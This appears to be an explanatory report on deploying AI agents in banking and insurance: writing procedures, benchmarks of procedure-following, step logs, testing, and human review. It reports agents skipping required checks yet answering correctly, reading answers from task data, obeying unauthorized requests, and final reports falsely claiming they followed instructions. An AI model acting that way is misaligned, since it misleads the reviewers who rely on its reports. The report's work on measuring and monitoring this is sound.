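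The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that cautious risk departments could delay AI projects, partly because they lacked people with the right skills. They also said that traditional validation was hard to sustain for generative AI and agents, and that data protection assessments and contract negotiations with vendors took time. Some questioned whether a human in the loop still made sense for agents and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits. The Bank didn't count how many held each view. The delays participants described mostly occur before an agent is in use, and therefore before anyone signs off on individual cases.

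Executives who spoke to Mousavizadeh and Ayles gave similar reasons. One said the risk team was already busy keeping AI away from sensitive data and clients' money. Another had trouble working out why agents did what they did, and a third found it hardest to connect agents to the bank's old computer systems.

Data access and reliability therefore seem to limit automation more than sign-off does at present, and the cost of running the model matters least. Firms keep reviewers partly because agents make mistakes, so an agent's unreliability can be mistaken for too much review. An insurer whose agent can't read scanned records would gain little by removing its clinicians, because somebody would still have to read the records. Sign-off could become the main limit as agents improve, because once an agent prepares files well, clinicians' review accounts for nearly all the remaining staff hours.

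Few firms seem to have reached that point. When the Cambridge researchers asked 321 financial firms how AI had affected jobs over the previous three years, 13% reported net losses, 13% reported net gains, 44% had seen minimal change and 30% were unsure. A firm could save many hours without cutting jobs if it used the time to handle more cases or reduce a backlog. But 55% of the industry respondents, and 76% of large financial institutions, said AI's value was difficult to measure, so many of them might not know whether they had saved any time. A firm can find out by timing a few hundred cases before introducing the agent and again afterwards, including the minutes people spend on review and corrections.

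## Writing the instructions and testing whether the agent follows them

After recording how its staff do a job and deciding where people will review it, a firm has to write the agent's instructions. The process record is a good source, but like an SOP it leaves gaps for trained staff to fill. An agent told only to "check the ownership" may use a different source for each customer and accept whatever it finds.

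### Rewriting one line of the customer check

Suppose the bank's SOP for new business customers tells analysts to "confirm the company's ownership and refer anything unusual". With the help of the process record, the bank could replace this line with six steps:

1. Search the company registry for the registration number on the application form, and save each shareholder's name and percentage. If the registry fails to respond twice, stop and send the case to an analyst.
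2. Add up the percentages. If the total is below 99% or above 101%, stop and send the case to an analyst.
3. If people hold all the shares directly, go to step 4. Otherwise, search the registry for each company that holds shares, and continue until every chain ends in a person. If a chain includes a trust or more than four companies, stop and send the case to an analyst.
4. Multiply the percentages along each chain. List every person whose total is 25% or more.
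5. If any chain includes a company, ask an analyst to approve the list. Do not screen any names until the analyst has approved it.
6. If screening later reveals an owner who is not on the list, stop and send the case to an analyst.

The numbers are invented, and a bank would take the 25% threshold from the rules that apply to it. Suppose a holding company owns 60% of the importer, and a woman owns half of the holding company. Under step 4, her share of the importer is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%, so she goes on the list. Her brother owns 40% of the holding company, so his share of the importer is 24% and he stays off the list.

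Each step has one main action and names its source and input. Conditions that a program could check replace the word "unusual". Step 3 includes the exception for companies without a chain to trace, and step 5 is the approval point the bank chose earlier. Step 6 covers cases like those in the event log where staff went back from screening to ownership. It sends such cases to a person because the agent would otherwise repeat the search that missed the owner.

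The stopping conditions need the most care, because agents are poor at judging when to ask for help. Scale Labs tested models on tasks with missing information. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 24% of the tasks when it had to decide whether to ask, although models solved 75–91% when they had all the information from the start. Newer models may judge this better, but if a bank can set a numeric threshold for stopping, it has little reason to rely on the agent to recognize an unusual case.

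There is some evidence that this kind of rewriting works. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports a side study in which one model, DeepSeek V3.2, was given business procedures in their original wording and in a more explicit version. Its success rate was 61% with the original wording and 83% with the explicit version. The explicit version used "MUST", "SHOULD" and "MAY", which internet engineers have used since 1997 to separate requirements from recommendations. It also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave the thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. Adding the keywords alone had made almost no difference in early experiments, and attaching a list of tools to the original wording barely helped either.

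However, part of the improvement came from correct answers that the model reached while skipping most of the prescribed steps. Their share of all correct answers rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because a precise rule also makes the answer easier to guess.

### Prose, decision tables, flow diagrams and code

Numbered prose is easy to write and lets an agent handle things the author did not foresee, but gaps in it are hard to see. For example, the bank's rule for clearing name matches by year of birth and birthplace doesn't say what to do if the sanctions list gives no birthplace. A decision table exposes this gap. Each fact can be the same, different or missing, so there are nine combinations, and somebody has to fill in all of them:

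| | Birthplace differs | Birthplace is the same | Birthplace is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year of birth differs** | Clear the match | Analyst decides | Analyst decides |
| **Year of birth is the same** | Analyst decides | Analyst decides, as a possible true match | Analyst decides |
| **Year of birth is missing** | Analyst decides | Analyst decides | Analyst decides |

Decision tables quickly become too large as you add facts. A table for five facts with three possible values each would need 243 cells, and nobody would check them all. Such tables suit decisions that depend on two or three facts.

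A flow diagram is better for showing the order of the work, especially where a case can go back or take one of several routes. The head of onboarding can follow the arrows and spot any that lead nowhere, and the agent can work from a text version of the same diagram. In *SOPRAG*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for industrial procedures. It stores each SOP as a graph of linked steps and turns the graph back into step-by-step text for the language model.

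Code is the most reliable format for a rule that needs no judgement. A few lines could apply the table above and would give the same result every time. But the head of onboarding may not be able to read them to confirm that they match the bank's policy. Code also fails on cases its author did not expect, which was the weakness of the older office robots.

A bank would probably use all four. Code could add up the shareholdings and apply the table for name matches, while the agent could follow prose instructions to judge whether the importer's expected payments make sense for its line of business. The main risk in mixing formats is that someone changes the threshold in the prose to 20% and forgets to update the code. Each rule should therefore have one master version, and the process owner should approve any change to it.

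### How well agents follow written procedures

Researchers at Amazon built *SOP-Bench*, the best-known test of whether agents follow written procedures. In the first version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the procedures, and two common types of agent completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average. For the newer version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), human experts drafted the procedures. A language model then polished the drafts and produced the test cases and software tools, which experts checked. This version has 2,411 tasks, from registering patients to classifying dangerous goods. The tools return stored answers, so every agent gets the same information.

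To make the procedures more realistic, the experts also added ambiguous wording, irrelevant details and unnecessary tools. Extra tools can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. On a video-labelling procedure, one agent succeeded in 37% of tasks with only the six tools it needed, but in 20.8% with 26 tools. The onboarding agent should therefore get only the tools its instructions mention.

Claude 4 Opus had the best average in the newer version, 72.4%. Claude 4.5 Opus, a later model, scored 68.3% with the same type of agent, so a firm can't assume that an upgrade will improve its results. Some agents completed every patient registration, but none got more than 58% on the "Know Your Business" procedure, which resembles our check on the importer. Part of the difficulty may come from the answer key. In 34 of the 90 published tasks, the correct answer is listed as "awaiting information" although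 the SOP requires escalation, so an agent that follows the SOP is marked wrong.

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on 397 tasks from 23 kinds of work for which departments at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, used such models. The best model scored 46 out of 100, but it got only about a third of the tasks fully right, as wrong answers in the right format earned a fifth of the credit. A common error, which the paper calls "route blindness", was to take the wrong branch or jump ahead because the model wrongly concluded that it had met the conditions for a later step. Models also tended to apply a general rule when the SOP gave priority to a more specific one. They misread some of the conversations in the tasks too, for example by recording a complaint from a customer who had threatened to complain and then decided to let the matter go.

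All of these models are now old. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), by Panavas, Minus and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, gives more recent models a harder test. Each of its 65 tasks puts an agent in an invented company with files, email and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The fields include finance, insurance and medical billing. The request is usually short, such as dealing with today's email according to the handbook, and sometimes the right response is to stop and notify someone. The researchers changed the approvers, thresholds and deadlines in each handbook so that a model can't rely on a version it has seen before.

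An agent passes only if it does everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids. In July 2026 the best model passed 36.2% of its attempts. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 52.3%, according to the leaderboard published with Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a group of tests based on professional work. That is fast progress for four months, but the agent still broke or missed at least one rule in almost half of its attempts. Allowing one mistake roughly doubled the leading models' scores in July, so many of the failures involved only a single mistake, though that mistake could be a payment made without its second approval.

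In July, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) found a similar gap between passing individual checks and completing whole tasks. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the checks but only 51% of the tasks. By December the list included newer models, but the top score was still 51.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*. Models did worst on human resources and IT support, which have the most policies to follow, and better on email.

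None of these figures predicts how often a particular bank's agent would fail. The bank can simplify its procedure, remove unnecessary tools and have people check the difficult steps. But it would be unwise to assume that even the best current model will follow all of a long SOP.

### Releasing one step at a time

Most of these tests give the agent the whole procedure at the start. Schabert (Amazon Web Services) and Peters (University of the Bundeswehr Munich) compared this with a stricter method. They put the same explicit instructions on a server that released each new step only after the agent had reported the result of the previous one, so the agent could not read ahead or choose its own order.

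They ran 15,475 trials on 13 business domains from SOP-Bench, with four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ministral 3 8B is small and cheap, and the other three are much more capable. Each model tried each task once with each method. The main measure was process adherence, which is how fully an agent carried out the prescribed steps, whatever its final answer. A trial counted as adherent if the agent used at least half of the tools the procedure called for. The table below leaves out one domain where this measure did not work.

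| Model | Adherence with the whole procedure | Adherence with one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points, which could be chance |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

All four models followed the process more often, but the three more capable ones gave slightly fewer correct answers. The business-customer check helps explain this. Schabert and Peters counted how many of the correct answers came from trials in which the agent had used fewer than half of the prescribed tools. Each model had 90 tasks:

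| Model | Correct with the whole procedure | Of these, most checks skipped | Correct with one step at a time | Of these, most checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

DeepSeek got 81% right when given the whole procedure and only 39% right when given one step at a time, so a manager who looked only at correct answers would have given it the whole procedure. But DeepSeek had skipped most of the checks in about half of the answers it got right that way. If such answers are left out, DeepSeek's total is 37 with the whole procedure and 35 with one step at a time, while Kimi's rises from 37 to 54. The flawed answer key makes the exact totals doubtful, but it does not affect the finding that agents often skipped the checks.

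Across all the procedures, correct answers of this kind fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.3% or less. The method itself causes some of that drop, because an agent has to report on each step before it can see the next.

The adherence measure is very loose. If a procedure calls for eight tools, an agent could use four, leave out the sanctions search and still count as adherent. The measure also ignores the order of the steps, the inputs the agent gives each tool and whether it uses the results. When the researchers required every expected tool, the result reversed for two models. GLM's adherence fell from 87% with the whole procedure to 84% with one step at a time, and Kimi's from 89% to 83%.

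The researchers argue that the stricter measure can't settle the matter, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs. They had to estimate the list, and the winner depended on how they estimated it. The small model skipped fewer checks under every definition they tried, so the benefit is well supported for that model but less certain for the more capable ones.

The study also leaves out the strongest closed models, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These may skip fewer checks when given the whole procedure, so releasing one step at a time might help them less. The tools were simulated and never timed out, whereas a real company registry can. The researchers had also used records from the step-by-step method to correct faults in the procedures, which may have favoured that method.

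Whether the method helps depends on how the procedure is structured. Counting only trials in which the agent followed the procedure and answered correctly, scores rose by an average of 40 percentage points on a check for fraudulent web traffic and 13 on patient registration. But they fell by 22 points on classifying videos and 14 on a complicated fraud procedure, both of which have many branches. An agent that sees one step at a time can't tell which facts it will need later, so it may discard one that decides the case. The method also took more than twice as long and cost two to three times as much, though a task still cost only about four cents with Kimi.

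The importer's application goes through identity, ownership, screening and rating in a fixed order, so the bank could give the agent the instructions for one stage at a time. Within the ownership stage, the agent may need all the instructions at once to follow a complicated chain of owners. Every customer needs a sanctions search, so the agent doesn't have to start it. Ordinary software can run the search on the approved list of owners and pass the results to the agent.

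### What the answer doesn't reveal

Suppose one applicant in 200 is on a sanctions list. An agent that never runs the search and always writes "no match found" will be right 99.5% of the time. The compliance manager sees the same sentence whether or not the agent searched, so even a careful manager can't tell from the text that the search was skipped, and would sign off.

Other researchers have found the same problem in customer service tests. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had a perfect outcome score, and found that it had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. Some violations were minor. In 11 instances, the agent did a sum without the calculator tool its instructions told it to use. Even if that sum was right, the next one may be wrong, and a reviewer will have no calculation to check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026)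 uses the term "corrupt success" for a right result that an agent reaches by breaking mandatory rules.

Agents score much lower when researchers grade the process as well as the outcome. *PolicyGuide* (2026) required agents in a telephone company's support department to reach the right outcome and to identify the customer, diagnose the fault before trying to fix it, get consent and check the result, in the proper order. A standard agent did this in 17.5% of 160 runs. A system that guided the agent through the whole workflow raised the figure to 56.2%, which still leaves many runs that a bank could not accept.

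Following the process doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared the two across 84 combinations of model and task type and found a correlation of about 0.60, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. Some models obeyed the rule for each step but got complex tasks wrong, and one often reached the right answer while breaking the rules. A firm therefore has to measure both whether an agent follows the rules and whether its answers are correct.

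The reviewer who signs off needs to see evidence of the checks alongside the agent's conclusion, because the agent's own assurance is not enough. Panavas and colleagues repeatedly saw final reports that claimed the agent had followed its instructions, whether or not it had, and *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes models that say they will follow instructions about process and then don't.

### The step log

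The evidence can come from a step log, which records everything the agent did in one case. The software that runs the tools should write the log, because it runs the searches and can record which ones took place. The agent can add its reasons in a separate field. For the importer's application, the log might contain the following.

| Entry | Example | Why somebody needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case, time and versions | The importer's application, 10:42, version 7 of the instructions, and the version of the language model | An auditor can find out which rules applied that day |
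| Step | Step 3, trace the holding company | A missing or misplaced step becomes visible |
| Tool and exact inputs | Registry search with the holding company's number | A search for the wrong number can produce a clean result |
| Result | A saved copy of the registry extract | The registry may have changed by the time anyone asks |
| Conclusion and rule | One owner at 30%, listed under step 4 | The reviewer can compare the conclusion with the evidence |
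| Exceptions and stops | The agent sent the list to an analyst because a company owns shares | The reviewer can see why the case left the usual route |
| Sign-off | The analyst's name, the time, what the screen displayed and any corrections | An auditor can tell what the analyst approved |

The log should record the result of each check next to the agent's conclusion, because an agent can run a check and then ignore the result, which Panavas and colleagues list among the common failures in their test. A log that recorded only "sanctions search completed" would show no problem even if the search had found a match and the agent had ignored it.

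The compliance manager doesn't have time to read all of this for every customer. The manager's screen could list the required checks, mark any that did not run, and link each conclusion to the saved result. Software can do the marking by comparing the log with the list of required steps. *AgentLTL* describes a more advanced system that checks an agent's records against written rules and can block a step that breaks them. The bank could also disable the approval button until every required check appears in the log.

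An auditor may need the full log two years later, including the entries for cases that nobody reviewed. The bank should store the log where neither the agent nor the people who write its instructions can change it. The log contains the same private details as the customer's file, or the patient's file at the insurer, and needs the same limits on access.

Step logs also make faulty instructions easier to repair. In a pilot run by Schabert and Peters, agents did badly on a customer service procedure when they received one step at a time. The logs showed that the problem was in two steps near the end, where the rule for escalating a case came before the rule for closing a case the agent had already resolved. Agents applied the first rule that seemed to fit. Another agent swapped the order in under a minute, and the accuracy loss compared with the other method fell from 14 percentage points to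 4. With only a record of wrong answers, someone would have had to read through hundreds of conversations to find the cause.

### Testing on past cases

Before launch, the bank can run the agent on applications that its analysts have already decided. A random sample of 200 files will give a fair idea of how the agent handles ordinary customers, but it may contain almost no unusual ones. If 1% of applicants are owned through trusts, the sample will include two on average and has a 13% chance of including none (0.99^200).

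The team should therefore add rare cases on purpose. It should include a few for every exception in the process record, and a few each for refusals, escalations and files in which staff went back a step. The team will also have to invent some situations that aren't in the files, such as the registry being out of service or a sales manager emailing the agent to say that a customer doesn't need screening. The email case matters because agents in the handbook test often obeyed a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it. The bank should report the results for rare and ordinary cases separately, because in a combined result 20 difficult files would make the agent look worse than it is on a normal day, or 200 easy ones would hide its failures.

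An agent tested on an old file needs the registry as it was on the day of the application, because today's registry may show different owners. The agent must not see the analyst's decision or anything the bank learned afterwards, or it may find the answer in the file instead of doing the work. This happened in a 14th SOP-Bench domain, on warehouse inspections, which Schabert and Peters excluded because a faulty tool gave results that contradicted the answer key. When given the whole procedure, the agent ignored the tool and read a value already in the task data, so it scored better than when it followed the steps.

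The analyst's old decision isn't always the right answer, because analysts make mistakes and follow unwritten rules. An agent can't know those rules unless somebody adds them to the instructions. Two experienced people could independently write down the correct result and required steps for every test case, then discuss the differences. In *PolicyGuide*, two of the researchers prepared the list of procedural checks this way. If the experts can't agree on a case, the instructions probably need another rule.

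For each run, the team should then check whether the answer is right, whether all the required steps took place in the right order, and whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have. The last check is easy to forget. In one task in the handbook test, the agent has to schedule three interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events, and it fails if the calendar doesn't end up with exactly 286. A bank could similarly check that the agent opened no other customer's file and sent no unnecessary emails.

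One run per case isn't enough. If the agent mishandles trusts in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Five runs still have a 59% chance of missing it, and 20 runs have a 12% chance. Twenty runs would be wasteful for every ordinary file, but they are practical for the few cases in which a mistake could let a sanctioned owner through the bank's checks.

As the team rewrites the instructions after each round of failures, the agent's score will rise partly because the instructions now fit those particular cases. Schabert and Peters acknowledge this weakness in their study, since they corrected procedures on the same tasks they later used for the results. A bank can avoid it by setting aside a third of the cases, including rare ones, and not using them until the instructions are final.

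The team should also decide beforehand what counts as a pass. The bank might accept wrong ratings in 2% of ordinary cases, since a person signs off on each rating, but not any run where the agent skipped a required check. If the agent fails on the cases set aside, the team can use them to improve the instructions, but it will need new cases for the next final test. The independent validators should also choose their own cases.

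## Whether reviewers catch the agent's mistakes

A firm can estimate how often its agent will be wrong by testing it on past cases. It then relies on reviewers to catch the errors, but reviewers miss some and occasionally change a correct answer to a wrong one. Sign-off can therefore make the results better or worse.

### When review lowers the error rate

Three numbers decide the matter:

- *e* is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong.
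- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

After review, the errors that remain are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct outputs. For every 1,000 outputs, the results would be as follows.

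| Agent's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 9 | 6.9% |
| 5% | 30 | 9.5 | 3.95% |
| 2% | 12 | 9.8 | 2.18% |
| 1% | 6 | 9.9 | 1.59% |

This reviewer removes almost a third of the errors of an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, but slightly increases the errors of an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. Review lowers the error rate only if the agent's own error rate, e, is greater than f / (d + f), which is about 2.4% here. A review that reduced errors when the bank launched its agent can therefore add errors after the agent improves, even if the reviewers work as before.

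The formula counts all errors equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the agent clears 1,000 sanctions matches, and 20 of the people it clears are actually on the sanctions list. The analyst catches 8 of them and holds up about 10 innocent customers. Errors rise from 20 to about 22, but the bank would still want the review. If clearing a sanctioned person does 100 times as much harm as delaying an innocent one, the review reduces total harm by about 40%.

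Review can also do more harm than good when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an insurer's agent approves 1,000 requests for physiotherapy, 20 of them wrongly, and the same kind of reviewer checks them all. The reviewer stops 8 unnecessary courses of treatment but wrongly denies about 10 patients. If a wrong denial does five times as much harm as an unnecessary course, the review triples the total harm. This is another argument for the state laws that require a clinician for denials but not for approvals.

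To allow for this, a firm can multiply each side by the harm involved. Review is worthwhile if e × d × (harm of a caught error) is greater than (1 − e) × f × (harm of an added error). The firm has to judge the harms, but it can measure d and f for its reviewers.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Most measurements come from medicine, where researchers have given doctors bad advice to test for automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's recommendation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians saw the real recommendations, while the rest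 saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with the real recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases for physicians with the real recommendations, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

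The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the average includes three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups scored equally on those, the physicians given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians had about 12 minutes per case, twice what our insurer allows for a review. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

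*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a larger randomised study that supports the same conclusion. Systematically biased AI reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing some of them image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly protect them.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much, predates language models. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the problem but did not eliminate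 it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as evidence that needs further testing. This caution is reasonable because radiologists in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. All of them diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating for its advice on each case, shown with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated the case ratings from the ratings of three language models from different families.

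The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the real benefit could be small, and the trial can't show which cue produced it. The planted errors may also have made the second cue seem more effective than it would be in practice. A language model can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted into another model's answer more easily than one it would have made itself, and language models often make the same mistakes. If a bank used such a light to flag doubtful ownership charts, it might show green for the charts that all the models misread.

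In intensive care, doctors did much better at stopping bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of two treatments, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers had written the six recommendations, and two were dangerous. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

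They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. With these figures, the formula implies that review reduces errors only when more than about 26% of the AI's recommendations are dangerous. That threshold is too high, because a doctor who rejects one safe dose will usually choose another safe dose, and experts don't know the ideal dose for sepsis. When measuring f, a firm should count only the changes that make an answer wrong. The 83% is probably also too high, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, because they used extreme doses, which are easier to recognise than ordinary mistakes.

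### Clinics, drafted messages and banks

Experiments don't show what happens on a normal working day. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians had advice from a language model. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, 67 of which reached the final notes. The clinicians therefore kept out 48, or 42%, close to the 40% in the example above.

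The same advice also fully removed an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the system. Clinicians can miss most of a system's harmful suggestions without leaving patients worse off on average if the system also catches some of the clinicians' mistakes.

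Doctors who edit AI drafts seem to miss errors at a similar rate. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. These results are only a rough guide to note-drafting software. Doctors checking a draft note were present for the conversation, which may help them spot errors, but they may also have less time to check than the doctors in the simulation, who had no patients waiting.

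The evidence on bank staff is thin. Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict, with an algorithm's help, whether loan applicants would repay. The participants could not reliably tell when the algorithm was accurate and did not rely on it more when it was. But they were not loan officers, who have more training and more to lose. FINRA's figures show that registered principals approve many noncompliant messages, but not how many they stop. Neither source gives a value of d for bank analysts who review sanctions matches or risk ratings.

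Reviewers in banks may also miss mistakes. True sanctions matches are rare, so an analyst who clears every alert may go months without seeing a problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite studies in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as repeated notifications increased, and an analyst's alerts are just as repetitive. A bank should therefore measure how well its own reviewers catch mistakes instead of relying on a figure from intensive care.

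### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Reviewers can also fail because their employer gives them no time to review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) alleges that the US health insurer Cigna let its doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file. A computer program called PxDx picked out the claims, and doctors signed off on the denials in large batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

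At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes each. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D blood test for one patient, himself a doctor, saying it was not medically necessary. The letter had the signature of a company doctor who, according to the same records, had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent, and it handled bills for completed treatment, but an insurer could review an agent's denials in the same way.

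Cigna disputes the account. In its motion to dismiss one of the resulting lawsuits, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the suits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. The company has also described PxDx as an "industry-standard review" similar to one Medicare's administrators have used for years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

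The main case, in California, is still undecided. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named patients, with permission to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By 24 August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to let the patients file their arguments for a class action by 29 October 2026, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses and documents.

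Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on a decision. Debby Day, a former doctor there who worked for the company for nearly 15 years, said she found errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease, and that her bosses told her to work faster. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed tests for epilepsy. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. This is one former employee's account, but it is a good example of an error that a fast reviewer would miss.

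### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns a different suspicion, that software in effect made the decisions even though doctors were present. Patients with Medicare Advantage plans, or their heirs, allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny cover for care after a hospital stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT, which said that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program had projected.

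One per cent of a 14-day stay is about three hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a clinician could hardly have added a day without missing the goal. If it applied to the average across many patients, clinicians could have lengthened some stays and shortened others, but they would still have had a reason to agree with the program overall.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said staff use the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The spokesperson also said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, and that the suit "has no merit".

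UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that the judge dismissed several of the patients' legal claims because federal law overrides them, but that the patients can still argue that the company broke this contract. An insurer may therefore have to prove that people really made its decisions, even where no AI law applies, if its own documents say that they do.

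The March 2026 order also shows what evidence a court may want. UnitedHealth had to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it designed the program to replace physicians' decisions, how it evaluated and paid staff who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay, and what its internal AI review board had done. It did not have to release the source code. A firm that sets targets for how often reviewers agree with its agent should expect to explain those targets to a judge.

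No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert evidence to support a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

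### False comfort or a real safeguard

Critics argue that human review can do harm by making a poor system look safe. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In a 2022 paper, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies encourage agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and let front-line staff take the blame. Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively. The Bank of England and FSB executives in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* are less sweeping, but they also consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

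Defenders reply that a signature tells the patient or customer whom to hold responsible. Sánchez contrasts an identifiable, licensed clinician with an AI system, for which responsibility is spread among its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its users. But a signature can put responsibility on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. A doctor who has seconds to review each claim is in that position. The manager who sets the pace has more control over the result, so an insurer that takes accountability seriously would hold that manager responsible for errors too.

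Another defence is that human reviewers can hear appeals. The high success rate of appeals against Medicare Advantage denials suggests that a second look often changes the outcome. However, this supports careful human review after a complaint more than quick review before every decision. Appeals also help only the small minority of patients who file them.

The best argument for review is that reviewers may know things the agent doesn't, because an agent has only the information that somebody has put into its systems. An analyst may know that the importer's accountant has just lost their licence, and a nurse may notice that the patient in the file is a newborn's mother. This argument holds only if reviewers have such knowledge and the time to use it. An insurer's clinician who reads the same file as the agent knows little beyond it, but can learn more by phoning the surgeon.

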